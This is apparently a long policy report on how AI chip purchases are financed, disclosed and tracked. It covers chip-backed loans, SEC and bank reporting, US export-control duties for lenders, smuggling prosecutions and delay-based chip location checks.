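The lenders concentrate on rent because the chips may be worth little by the time the loan ends. For accounting purposes, the agreement spreads the cost of the equipment evenly over six years, so servers that went into use in July 2026 would lose about nine tenths of their book value by November 2031, when the loan ends. Their market price may be higher than their book value, as recent rents for older Nvidia chips suggest, but a lender cannot count on this five years ahead. It expects the customer contracts to repay the loan and treats the chips as a reserve. Learning what each customer computes would cost money, might break confidentiality and would seldom change the expected repayment.

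How the machines are used could matter to the lenders if it created a legal risk. In the May agreement, CoreWeave promises that the borrower will not knowingly use the loan to support business with anyone under sanctions. The agreement lists Cuba, Iran, North Korea and certain regions of Ukraine as sanctioned places, but not China, and its definition of sanctions does not name export controls on AI chips. A breach of those controls would more clearly fall under the borrower's general duty to obey the law, which has an exception for breaches that are unlikely to seriously harm its business or the lenders' position. The lenders therefore rely largely on the borrower's own statements about a risk that depends on who uses the machines.

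That risk could still affect lenders directly, because if a court or an authority forced CoreWeave to stop serving a customer, the income from that contract would stop too. A suspended customer contract becomes an event of default unless the borrower replaces it with a comparable one, normally within 90 days. At present, lenders can usually leave questions about what a developer trains to the provider and its lawyers, but they would have a financial reason to ask if laws made access to computing depend on the answer.

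Resale value gives lenders a smaller reason to care how the servers have been used. A buyer of used servers would want to know their age, condition, warranty and network equipment, and perhaps how hard the previous user had run them. The May agreement covers some of this. CoreWeave can transfer used servers to the borrower only if they have been in service for no more than six months and have worked solely for the customer whose contract they will continue to serve. The lenders thus learn something about how long the machines have run and for whom, but the rule does not depend on the type of work.

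If a customer contract ends early because of a breach, for example when the customer collapses, the lenders can demand repayment and take control of the equipment. They would then have to find another customer, and would need to know whether the cluster's network suits large training runs or only smaller jobs. They would also have to deal with any data and models the old customer had left on the machines. Even then, they would mainly want to know what the cluster is capable of, whereas an AI authority would want to know how the customer had used it, which may be much harder to establish after the customer has gone.

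### Purchases without a chip lender

All of this applies only when someone borrows against the chips. A company that pays from its own cash has no lender to inform. If a company issues general corporate bonds, its bondholders rely on the whole business for repayment, so they read its published accounts and credit ratings and ordinarily have no reason to receive a list of racks or a particular customer's contract. If such a company bought 62,000 chips, its bondholders might see only a rise in total investment.

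No complete count exists of how AI hardware was paid for in 2026, but its total cost can be roughly estimated. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply that the world had the equivalent of about 11 to 17 million H100s at the end of 2025. If that total doubled during 2026, the additional hardware would have cost between $320 billion and $480 billion, assuming a price of $70,000 for a GB300 that is 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

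The three CoreWeave loans of 2026 total $14.2 billion. Adding the $35 billion arrangement for Anthropic's chips gives about $49 billion, or 10 to 15 percent of the estimated spending. Including SpaceX's $44 billion financing would raise the share to between 19 and 29 percent, although the chips it pays for should arrive in 2027. On these assumptions, about 70 to 90 percent of the spending involved no lender with the chips as collateral.

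The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about growth. If the world's stock had tripled, the spending would be twice as high and the share outside these loans would be 85 to 95 percent. However, the sum includes only five deals, and counting other compute providers' loans against their chips would lower that share. The estimate is good enough to show that lenders' records cover a minority of purchases, but not to show precisely how small it is.

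The purchases in that minority are also skewed toward compute providers and young AI developers. Borrowing against chips suits these companies because they have large contracts but weak or no credit ratings. The biggest technology companies can borrow more cheaply on their own credit or pay from profits. Lenders may therefore have a detailed record of a cluster that a developer rents from CoreWeave but no record of a larger one that a company such as Google builds for itself.

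## What financial disclosure and banking rules pass on to the authorities

CoreWeave's lenders hold purchase orders, serial numbers and customer contracts, but they have no general duty to send these to an authority. Some of this information still gets out, because listed companies must publish their largest deals and banks report their loans to supervisors. Lenders also risk penalties if they knowingly finance the illegal export or use of chips. This export rule is the main one that makes lenders ask who will use the hardware.

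### Contracts that listed companies must publish

A company listed in the United States must report a material agreement outside its ordinary business to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days. The report goes on Form 8-K, which anyone can read online. The company usually also has to file the contract itself, either then or with a later quarterly or annual report. CoreWeave published its loan agreements under these rules.

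The company may first remove parts of the contract. Since 2019 it has not needed the SEC's permission to black out terms that are immaterial to investors and that it normally keeps confidential. It can also leave out immaterial schedules, as CoreWeave did with its list of purchase orders. SEC staff may ask for the full text to check that the company has not hidden something investors need. But a customer's name or a site address could be immaterial to investors and still matter a great deal to an export-control agency.

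Many chip purchase contracts are never filed, because a company generally need not file contracts made in the ordinary course of business. One exception is a contract to buy property or equipment worth more than 15 percent of the company's fixed assets. A cloud company with $200 billion of fixed assets could therefore sign a $29 billion chip contract without exceeding that threshold, although about $900 million of GB300 chips can support a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. According to Mondaq, JPMorgan expected the five largest US cloud companies to invest $697 billion in 2026, an average of about $139 billion each. A $900 million purchase would be less than 1 percent of that average.

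### Security notices, ratings and private placements

A lender that takes chips as security normally files a public notice, called a UCC (Uniform Commercial Code) financing statement, in the state where the borrower is organised. Filing establishes the lender's claim ahead of other creditors. The notice must name the borrower and the lender or its agent, and describe the collateral. "All assets" is a sufficient description, and the lender need not state the size of the loan. Someone who already knew the name CoreWeave Financing DDTL V could use these notices to find the lenders' agent, but probably not to learn how many servers secured the loan.

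Many chip financings are private placements, in which the issuer sells notes to large investors without registering them with the SEC and gives the offering document only to those investors. Rating agencies may also see these confidential documents. If a rating is public, the agency normally publishes its reasons, which can include the main lease terms. A private rating goes only to the issuer and the investors it chooses.

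Private notes can become partly visible when a public fund buys them. According to *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, State Street Global Advisors' summary of one such holding, Apollo provided $3.5 billion in February 2026 towards a $5.4 billion purchase of GPUs. A special-purpose vehicle set up by Apollo and the investment firm Valor bought the chips and leased them to SpaceX for five years. American life insurers also list the bonds they hold in annual statements to state regulators, so an otherwise obscure vehicle may be named there.

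SpaceX had to publish more about its Valor leases when it prepared to list its shares. It paid $885 million under them in 2025 and $857 million in the first two months of 2026, according to World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments*. The increase suggests that SpaceX was leasing much more hardware, though early or one-off payments could also explain it. SpaceX had to treat some of the leases as loans because, under accounting rules, it still controlled the equipment it had sold and rented back. Pau and Weinberg reported in *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year* that this added $4.5 billion to its recorded debt.

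Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reported that an earlier draft gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus II, a SpaceX data centre, but that this figure was deleted before the listing. The figure probably excluded the chips, since H100 servers alone would cost about $25 million per megawatt at $31,000 per chip. SEC staff review draft prospectuses, so the regulator may have a figure that readers of the later version do not.

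### The SpaceX and Hyperion vehicles

SpaceX had been listed for four months when it agreed to the chip financing that Apollo and Goldman Sachs completed in November 2026. It signed a binding commitment with an Apollo-managed entity on Saturday 24 October and reported it to the SEC two days later. The table combines Asianet Newsable's account of that filing with CNA's and TechRadar's accounts of the November sale.

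| | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | About $40 billion of principal payments in October, about $44 billion of notes in November | Price per chip, full repayment schedule |
| Hardware | Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and related equipment | Number of chips |
| Owner | An Apollo-managed entity, which leases the equipment to SpaceX | All the investors behind it |
| Timing | Delivery in batches from the first half of 2027, leases of 5 to 5¼ years | Date and size of each batch |
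| Location | On the ground, not in orbit | The sites |
| Use | SpaceX's Grok models and its cloud customers | Which customers, and how much training |

The filing gave the authorities more than two months' notice of the first deliveries. It was better evidence than a press announcement, because SpaceX had made a binding commitment and could face legal action if it misled investors. But it soon went out of date. ABC Money's *Apollo, Goldman price $44bn SpaceX financing for GPU buildout* (2026) noted that the arrangers raised about $4 billion more than the October target, so a hardware estimate based on the filing would be about 9 percent too low.

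The November news reports are also incomplete. TechRadar listed three classes of notes, of $25.17 billion, $4.4 billion and $2.564 billion, which leaves about $12 billion of the total unexplained. Neither TechRadar nor CNA gave credit ratings for the notes. Musk said that SpaceX's own investment-grade rating had helped secure the money, but a rating agency can rate a whole company without counting its chips. An agency rating these notes would have more reason to ask for the number of chips, since investors would depend on their resale value if SpaceX stopped paying.

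The missing chip count matters because the published sum could buy anywhere from 360,000 to about 630,000 chips. SpaceX's contract to rent computing to Anthropic is easier to measure, because it is reported to give Anthropic access to roughly 325,000 Nvidia GPUs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*). A company may want investors to know how much computing it has sold, but it has a commercial reason to keep the number of chips it buys private, since anyone could divide the total price by that number to find out what Nvidia charged.

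The joint venture that issued $27 billion of bonds to finance Meta's Hyperion campus pays for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, so its accounts would not show how many chips Meta installs. Meta announced the main terms in October 2025, including leases with an initial term of four years and a guarantee of part of the campus's value. S&P Global published an A+ rating for the bonds. The public therefore knows the site, the tenant and the guarantee, details that are not public for most private placements, but not how much computing power the campus contains.

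Lease commitments can appear in the notes to a company's accounts long before they appear as debt. According to Moody's figures reported by Mondaq, the five largest US cloud companies had disclosed about $969 billion of lease commitments, more than two thirds of which was not yet on their balance sheets. A financial regulator can add up these sums across companies, but to work out how much computing they represent, it would need details of each lease, including whether the rent covers chips or only a building.

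### The SEC staff letter on data centre bonds

Data centre owners also raise money through securitisation, in which a vehicle issues bonds and repays them with income from particular assets. If the bonds are legally "asset-backed securities", the sponsor must keep part of the risk. If an outside firm has checked the assets behind rated bonds, the issuer or underwriter must also publish that firm's findings through the SEC. These duties can apply even to private placements.

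In July 2026 the law firm Latham & Watkins asked SEC staff whether data centre securitisations meet the definition of an asset-backed security. Staff replied on 29 July that they do not (Stan, 2026, *The SEC staff agreed data centre securitisation sits outside Dodd-Frank risk retention*). An asset-backed security depends on assets that turn into cash within a finite period, as a mortgage does when the borrower repays it. A data centre still exists after its owner has repaid the bonds, and may have gained value.

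The letter applies when the vehicle owns the data centre itself and pays investors from its operating income, according to the law firm Dechert. Alston & Bird's *SEC Releases Guidance on Data Center Securitizations* (2026) cautions that deals involving one property and one borrower still need separate analysis. Akin's *SEC Staff Guidance Clarifies the Exchange Act ABS Analysis* notes that the letter gives only the staff's view, which the SEC's commissioners have not adopted.

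The SEC staff letter exempting data-centre bonds from key securitization rules probably removes little information about AI computing. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations* says that issuers had followed some of the rules voluntarily since 2018 because they were unsure whether the rules applied. They now have less reason to do so, but the lost disclosures would mostly have concerned the property and its income. The staff's reasoning also fits chips poorly, because a chip may lose most of its value before its owner has repaid the debt, and a financing vehicle like SpaceX's depends on leases that end. Advisor Perspectives' *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (2026) reported that staff contrasted data centres with loans and leases, so issuers of notes backed by chip leases cannot assume that the letter covers them.

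### What bank supervisors collect

Bank supervisors receive far more information than the public does. In the United States, banks with at least $100 billion of assets report each corporate loan of $1 million or more to the Federal Reserve every quarter. The banks give the borrower's name and industry, the amounts promised and drawn, the purpose, the type of collateral and their own estimate of the risk of default. US agencies also review a sample of loans of $100 million or more that several banks share. The European Central Bank collects loan-by-loan data on lending to companies from €25,000 upwards.

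These returns should include a large bank's share of a CoreWeave loan, but it would be hard to find. The industry codes have no category for AI. Data centre operators share a code with web-hosting companies, and a bank might classify an SPV as a leasing or finance company. The collateral categories are also broad, so a supervisor could see that a loan was secured by equipment but not that the equipment was AI chips. Bank examiners can ask for the full loan file, which may contain the customer contract and the list of racks.

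Bank supervisors would ask about loans for AI compute to find out whether the bank will be repaid. The Bank of England warned in its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* that growing links between AI companies and credit markets could turn a fall in AI share prices into losses on loans. Supervisors therefore need to know whether several banks depend on the same AI developer, how much Nvidia or Google has guaranteed, and how much used chips would sell for. They have no obvious need to know whether the developer is training a model. They also keep their records confidential, so an AI authority could not expect routine access.

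Supervisors could collect more information about banks' customers, because banks already have some of it. Natixis, a French bank, counted $48 billion of syndicated loans to South-East Asian data centres since 2023, of which $3.6 billion involved Chinese owners and tenants, according to The Jakarta Post's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). A supervisor could ask every bank for the same breakdown.

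### The ban on financing export violations

US export rules apply directly to lenders. General Prohibition 10, enforced by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), forbids anyone, in any country, to finance or service an item under US export control while knowing that a violation involving the item has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. In October 2024, BIS issued guidance to lenders on how to comply (*Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions*, 2024).

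The BIS guidance created no new legal duty, but Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2024) argued in *BIS Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions, Highlighting Compliance Considerations for Non-Exporters* that it implicitly raised the standard for banks. The law firm Paul Weiss observed that BIS appeared to indicate formally for the first time that it could take action against financial institutions themselves. Much of the advice concerns goods shipped to Russia, and BIS wrote it before large loans on AI chips had spread to Asia.

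"Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer it if a bank consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. For example, a borrower might say that a cluster is for an unnamed customer and refuse to say more. If the bank kept paying out the loan and the use turned out to be illegal, the bank could be at risk even if it had never seen direct evidence of smuggling.

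BIS singled out four warning signs, any of which may be enough to establish knowledge. The examples in the second column are hypothetical.

| Warning sign | Example in a chip loan |
|---|---|
| A customer refuses to give details such as end users, intended use or company ownership | A compute provider will not tell the bank who rents its cluster |
| A party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted list | The main tenant has nearly the same name as a listed company |
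| A party shares premises with certain listed companies, or a transaction involves an address that BIS considers high-risk | The borrower's office is also that of a listed chip reseller |
| A payment due from a country of concern is rerouted at the last minute | A new Singapore company suddenly pays a Chinese tenant's rent |

BIS advises banks to check customers against its restricted lists before accepting them and regularly afterwards, and to check the customers' customers where appropriate. It recommends immediately screening the names and addresses of the parties to cross-border payments likely to involve exports against the lists it considers riskiest, but it does not expect banks to examine every payment for warning signs before processing it. If a bank discovers a warning sign afterwards and cannot resolve it, BIS recommends that the bank stop dealing with the parties concerned.

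A bank may generally rely on what a customer says about compliance unless it has reason to doubt the customer. The US Bureau of Industry and Security does not confirm to third parties that an export licence exists, so the bank has to get a copy from the customer. The system therefore depends heavily on customers' honesty and works best when a bank already has a reason to look closely.

US banks must report suspected export violations to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, in a suspicious activity report. They may not tell the customer. FinCEN asks banks to include the term "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT" in reports about possible evasion outside Russia and Belarus, which makes these reports easy to search for. After a bank files a report, BIS may give it information that establishes knowledge of a violation. The bank must then avoid financing the items concerned,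 if necessary by ending the customer relationship.

Suspicious activity reports give the authorities names, accounts and payments that no securities filing contains. But a bank files one only when it suspects something, and a large, lawful purchase of chips for a training run would not give it a reason to file.

### The Indonesian chip loan

The debt-market news service 9fin reported that bankers were working on a loan of about $3 billion to $4 billion secured on GPUs for a data centre in Indonesia. Some of the end users were Chinese companies, and the bankers were struggling to find a structure that their legal departments would accept. 9fin did not name the borrower.

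The most likely candidate is Zankore, a compute provider backed by the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, Nokia and Nvidia. w.media's *Indosat seeks US$ 2 billion loan to buy advanced chips* (2026) reported in August that Indosat had hired Citigroup to arrange a loan. In September, Zankore signed a loan for up to $3.1 billion, with Citigroup as its adviser. Indosat had previously rented about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips to the Chinese company INF Tech, according to Tom's Hardware.

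Other details do not match 9fin's description. 9fin expected Asia Pacific banks to provide most of the money, but FinanceAsia's *Zankore lands $3.1bn syndicated loan for AI infrastructure buildout* listed the lenders as Citi, ING, Natixis, UOB and QNB. Only UOB, of Singapore, is based in that region. Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* reported that Zankore has only US customers and that American fintech companies would use the chips. The lenders and customers may have changed during the negotiations, or 9fin may have described another deal. The match is plausible but unproven, so Zankore is not a reliable example of a loan with Chinese end users.

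At the time of the signing, a Chinese company could often rent such chips legally. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explained that the US ban on sales to Chinese companies did not generally stop them from using chips in other countries remotely, so a bank that knew of a Chinese customer did not necessarily know of a violation. New rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed this, and Zankore's lenders had to reassess the project.

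Sending advanced chips to Indonesia and four other countries now normally requires a US licence. A second rule, which applies worldwide, requires a licence if the supplier knows that a data centre will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, which would cost about $23 million at $31,000 each. A single modest customer in a project the size of Zankore's could exceed that limit.

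The Jakarta Post reported that Zankore's lenders are asking whether it may legally import the chips and use them in Indonesia, including to provide computing remotely. They are also considering what would happen if the United States delayed, refused or withdrew a licence. Zankore had drawn none of the money by early December. According to Hindustan Times, the lead banks need clearance from BIS through outside lawyers before they can resume work. The financing was also held up because Zankore had not approved its final financial model and Nvidia had not settled the terms of its support.

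The licence requirement for Indonesia has an exemption if the ultimate consignee or end user is headquartered or has its ultimate parent in the United States and the parties meet monthly reporting rules. Having US customers does not automatically satisfy the first condition, because Zankore, which would receive and run the chips, is Indonesian. Lawyers would have to establish whether an American company that only rents computing from Zankore counts as the end user. Nvidia had agreed to buy up to 100 megawatts of unsold computing, which complicates the check further because the lenders could know that Nvidia would pay for it without knowing who would eventually use it.

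A careful lender would ask for the name and ultimate parent of every direct customer, how much computing each may use, and whether each can resell it. It would need to keep asking throughout a five-year loan, because the worldwide rule can apply when a data centre takes on a new customer after the chips have arrived. Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith told Reuters that lenders may require proof of a licence before releasing money, and that data centre operators may ask customers to report changes in ownership or use. CoreWeave's May agreement, by contrast, allows one customer to replace another with little examination of the new customer beyond its ability to pay.

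Under the worldwide rule, a lender's income could depend on what the financed chips are used for, which ordinary loan reports do not contain. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* described a limited exclusion for computing used exclusively for certain commercial recommendation systems, which suggest products or posts to users. A company relying on it must file with BIS. Lenders are already asking whether the compute provider PaleBlueDot needs a licence for a South Korean site meant to serve Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. If Xiaohongshu used the chips only to recommend posts, the project might qualify for the exclusion, but training a general language model on them would not.

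Most of what lenders learn from these checks stays with them and their lawyers. BIS sees it only if someone applies for a licence, files a required report or discloses a possible violation.

### Lenders and owners outside the rules

Private credit funds provided most of the early loans against chips in Asia, according to 9fin. General Prohibition 10 applies to these funds as it does to banks, but the funds have weaker reporting duties. In 2024 FinCEN adopted a rule that would have required many investment advisers, including those that manage private credit funds, to file suspicious activity reports from January 2026, but it has since postponed the rule to 2028. US advisers to private funds give the SEC confidential data on the funds' size, borrowing and investments, mostly without details of each loan. If a bank lends to a private credit fund, the bank's supervisor may see only that loan,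 not the chips the fund has financed.

Banks are becoming more involved in the region. The journalists Chuang and Liu found that banks had played key roles in about $3.8 billion of chip loans to Zankore, PaleBlueDot and GMI Cloud. Banking supervisors should therefore be able to examine more of the lending. However, borrowers whose customers might draw scrutiny may prefer private funds, which 9fin described as more willing to take risks. Stricter checks at banks could therefore push the least transparent projects towards lenders that report less.

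Ownership can also be hard to establish in the United States. People can form a limited liability company in Delaware without telling the state who owns or manages it. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to give FinCEN a confidential register of beneficial owners, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report, and they do not have to name owners who are US persons.

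This loss matters less for the largest SPVs, because the Act had already exempted listed companies and their wholly owned subsidiaries. CoreWeave's borrowing vehicles would probably never have appeared in the register, and their owner is publicly known anyway. The loss matters more for small private companies that buy or resell chips, because they publish no accounts and a front company could be cheap to set up. US banks generally still have to identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company that opens an account, and one person who controls it. The authorities can demand that information in an investigation, but they first have to know which bank to ask.

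## What shipping and ownership records show about AI chips

A front company that resells chips may publish no accounts, but shipping AI servers to a data centre abroad produces documents at every stage, and customs officers and export-control agencies can demand them. Most of these documents are based on a statement by a company that wants the sale to go through, and few people later check that statement against the machines.

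### From the purchase order to the asset ledger

The table follows a typical export sale. BIS is the US export-control agency.

| Record | Who writes it | Who checks it | Size | Owner | Location | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer | Seller | Number and model ordered | Intended buyer | Delivery address | No |
| Export licence | BIS, from the exporter's application | BIS and other US agencies | Maximum quantity | Buyer and named end user | Approved destination | As declared |
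| End-user statement | Buyer or end user | Exporter, sometimes BIS | Often | Claimed end user | Claimed site | As claimed |
| Customs declaration | Exporter, importer or an agent | Customs, mostly by sampling | Quantity and value | Named recipient | Destination country | No |
| Bill of lading or air waybill | Carrier, from the shipper's details | Seldom anyone | Packages and weight | Sender and recipient | Ports or airports | No |
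| Delivery receipt | Recipient | Carrier and seller | Packages | Recipient | Delivery address | No |
| Serial number | Chip or server maker | Maker, buyer or inspector | Yes, if the list is complete | First buyer | Only if someone reads it on site | No |
| Asset ledger | Owner | Auditors, by sampling | Yes | Yes | Usually | Seldom |

The export licence is the strongest of these records because BIS reviews the sale before the goods leave. The exporter has to name the parties and the intended use, and BIS can consult the State, Defense and Energy departments. But many sales do not need a licence. Until the rules of November 2026, a seller could generally send advanced chips to a non-Chinese company in Indonesia without one, so BIS had no application to review.

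Much of what BIS knows about the end user comes from the end-user statement, which is the buyer's own promise. An exporter can check the names against restricted lists, look up the company and visit the site, but it cannot easily find out whether the buyer already plans to resell the chips to someone else.

US export declarations cover only goods that leave the United States. The exporter must include the recipient, the value and any licence number. If a factory in Taiwan sends a server to Malaysia, US customs receives no declaration, even though US export rules may still apply to the chips inside.

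A bill of lading is a carrier's receipt for goods, and an air waybill is the equivalent for air freight. Carriers copy the description of the goods from the shipper and normally do not open the boxes. The weight is a rough check on that description, since an Nvidia server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms. Outsiders can buy US customs data on cargo carried by ship, but customs does not release the equivalent data for aircraft, which carry many expensive electronics.

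A serial number links the paperwork to a particular machine. Investigators who find a server in China can use its number to trace the first buyer, but they have to find the server first. The asset ledger is the only one of these records that a company keeps up to date for as long as it owns the hardware. Auditors check samples of it, mainly to make sure that the company has not overstated what it owns. A company that had secretly sold its servers would have a reason to leave them in the ledger.

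### What accurate papers leave out

Customs codes do not separate AI servers from other computers. Nearly all trading countries use the Harmonized System, which sorts goods by six-digit codes. Its heading 8471, "automatic data-processing machines", covers everything from laptops to AI servers, and even the narrower code for processing units includes both AI servers and ordinary ones. Countries can add their own digits, and US exporters must also enter an export-control classification that distinguishes advanced AI hardware. But exporters choose that classification themselves, so it helps little against someone who is lying. An average value of $250,000 per machine would suggest AI servers, but only in data that separates individual shipments.

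Even accurate records go out of date when chips move. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, has been under US and Singaporean investigation for more than a year over suspected chip diversion, and denies any wrongdoing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre ended the company's contract in April 2026 and gave the 68.4 megawatts of capacity to someone else. That is enough power for about 55,000 H100s, not counting networking and cooling. Any chips there would have needed a new site, but the delivery papers would still show the old address. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in November that his company had counted every GPU that Megaspeed deployed, but that count would also be outdated if the chips had since moved.

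Shipping records can also be correct without showing who uses the chips remotely. When the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang on 3 December 2026, its chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Two US prosecutions

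In Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas investigation, the shipping papers misdescribed the goods. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas reports in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At $31,000 each, that would be about 5,200 chips.

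For a November 2024 shipment, Hsu supplied papers that falsely described the chips as "Computer Servers" (Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*). The chips went to Singapore and then to Hong Kong without the required licence. An AI server could truthfully carry the same description, so the words alone gave a customs officer little reason to open the boxes. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. They allege that in Gong's case, intermediaries claimed to be buying for customers who needed no licence, and the export papers called the chips generic computer parts.

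Prosecutors did not explain in the release what first led investigators to Hsu. The evidence they described came largely from outside the shipping papers. Hsu and his company had allegedly received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, the kind of payment that banks may report as suspicious. Covering Katy reports that Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. Those chips would have cost about $1 million, a very small part of the total.

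The second case is much larger, and most of its paperwork may have been accurate. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of a US server maker, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) identified the company as Supermicro. The defendants are presumed innocent.

According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the maker in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that false documents named the company as the end user, while the company and the defendants had servers repacked and sent on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.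 At $31,000 to $70,000 per chip, that would be roughly 7,300 to 16,500 chips, or about half of what a developer would need for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

The orders and deliveries in South-East Asia took place, so purchase orders and receipts could have matched the invoices. The end-user statement was false, but nobody could tell that from the other documents. Inspections should have caught the problem, but the group allegedly showed the maker's auditors thousands of non-working replicas in August 2025 and later prepared some of them, with serial-number labels, for a Commerce Department inspection. An inspector who only compared labels with a list might have concluded that every server was there. Switching on a sample of machines would have been a much better test.

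Prosecutors also did not say in this release what first exposed the scheme. They cited camera footage of people preparing the replicas, and encrypted messages about quantities, destinations in China and how to mislead the maker's compliance staff. Several people at more than one company allegedly knew the truth, which suggests that insiders could be a better source than the paperwork. The Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean.com's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

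### Estimates of how many chips are smuggled

Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators have found. The best-known estimate of the total comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Its paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody records the total, so the estimate relies on press reports of particular deals and other indirect evidence.

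Evidence since then is mostly dollar totals for individual buyers and networks. The $2.5 billion of servers in the New York case would contain about 36,000 to 81,000 chips. The purchases cover two years, and prosecutors have not said how many of the chips reached China. If most did, the lower end of the 2024 estimate would look too low, since a single buyer would account for several times that number. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the whistleblower bill, cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions of over $100 million each. At $31,000 per chip, eight such transactions would cover at least 26,000 chips.

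Trade records show far less. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes, according to Tom's Hardware. The alleged New York scheme moved about 38 times as much in a few weeks. C4ADS also linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, but those purchases alone are not evidence of smuggling. Huang told senators that Nvidia had found no proof of chip smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating.

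Huang did tell the committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He blamed a supply chain in which the diversion happens with "our customers' customers' customer", as reported in *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026). Nvidia has a clear interest in placing the problem far from itself, but his description fits both prosecutions, in which intermediaries stood between the original seller and the buyers in China.

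### Working out a chip's location from signal delay

A chip can provide evidence of its own location after delivery. A server at a known address, sometimes called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Without the signature, any computer near the landmark could answer in the chip's place.

No signal travels faster than light, so the time until the reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be:

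Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2, or about 1,500 km, away. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. Cables also take detours, and network equipment and the chip need time to respond, so the real distance is usually shorter still. The firm limit remains 1,500 km, because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

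Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away, so a signed reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is not there or in mainland China. The reply can't show whether the chip is in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, since both are well within range. Several landmarks in different places would narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

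The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there could rule China out only if the reply came back in under a millisecond. Ordinary network delays could easily exceed that, even for a chip in the same city.

A quick reply can prove that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow reply does not prove that it is far away, because a busy network or the operator can delay the reply from a nearby chip. A reply that takes 60 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 9,000 km of the landmark, a range that includes all of China if the landmark is in Singapore. An authority could not treat a slow reply as evidence of smuggling, but it could ask the owner for an inspection.

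A chip that does not respond to a location test may be broken, switched off, kept off the internet for security reasons or in the wrong country, so the lack of a response is ambiguous. A response proves the chip's location only at the moment of the test, and only if the secret key has stayed inside the chip. It does not identify the chip's owner, user or workload.

### Nvidia's location software

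Nvidia has built a version of this method into its software. In December 2025 the company was demonstrating an optional feature that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia made the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May (Nvidia 2026). Customers install a small program on their servers that sends data about the chips to an Nvidia cloud service. Nvidia published the program's code so that others can check what it collects. Most of Fleet Intelligence's functions help operators run data centres, for example by finding overheated or underused chips.

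CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which relays a report from The Register, explained that each data centre GPU receives a digital certificate during manufacture and uses it to sign measurements such as power use, temperature and network delay. Nvidia and BIS could then compare the result with the address on an export licence. This check is stronger than a serial-number sticker because a non-working replica cannot sign anything.

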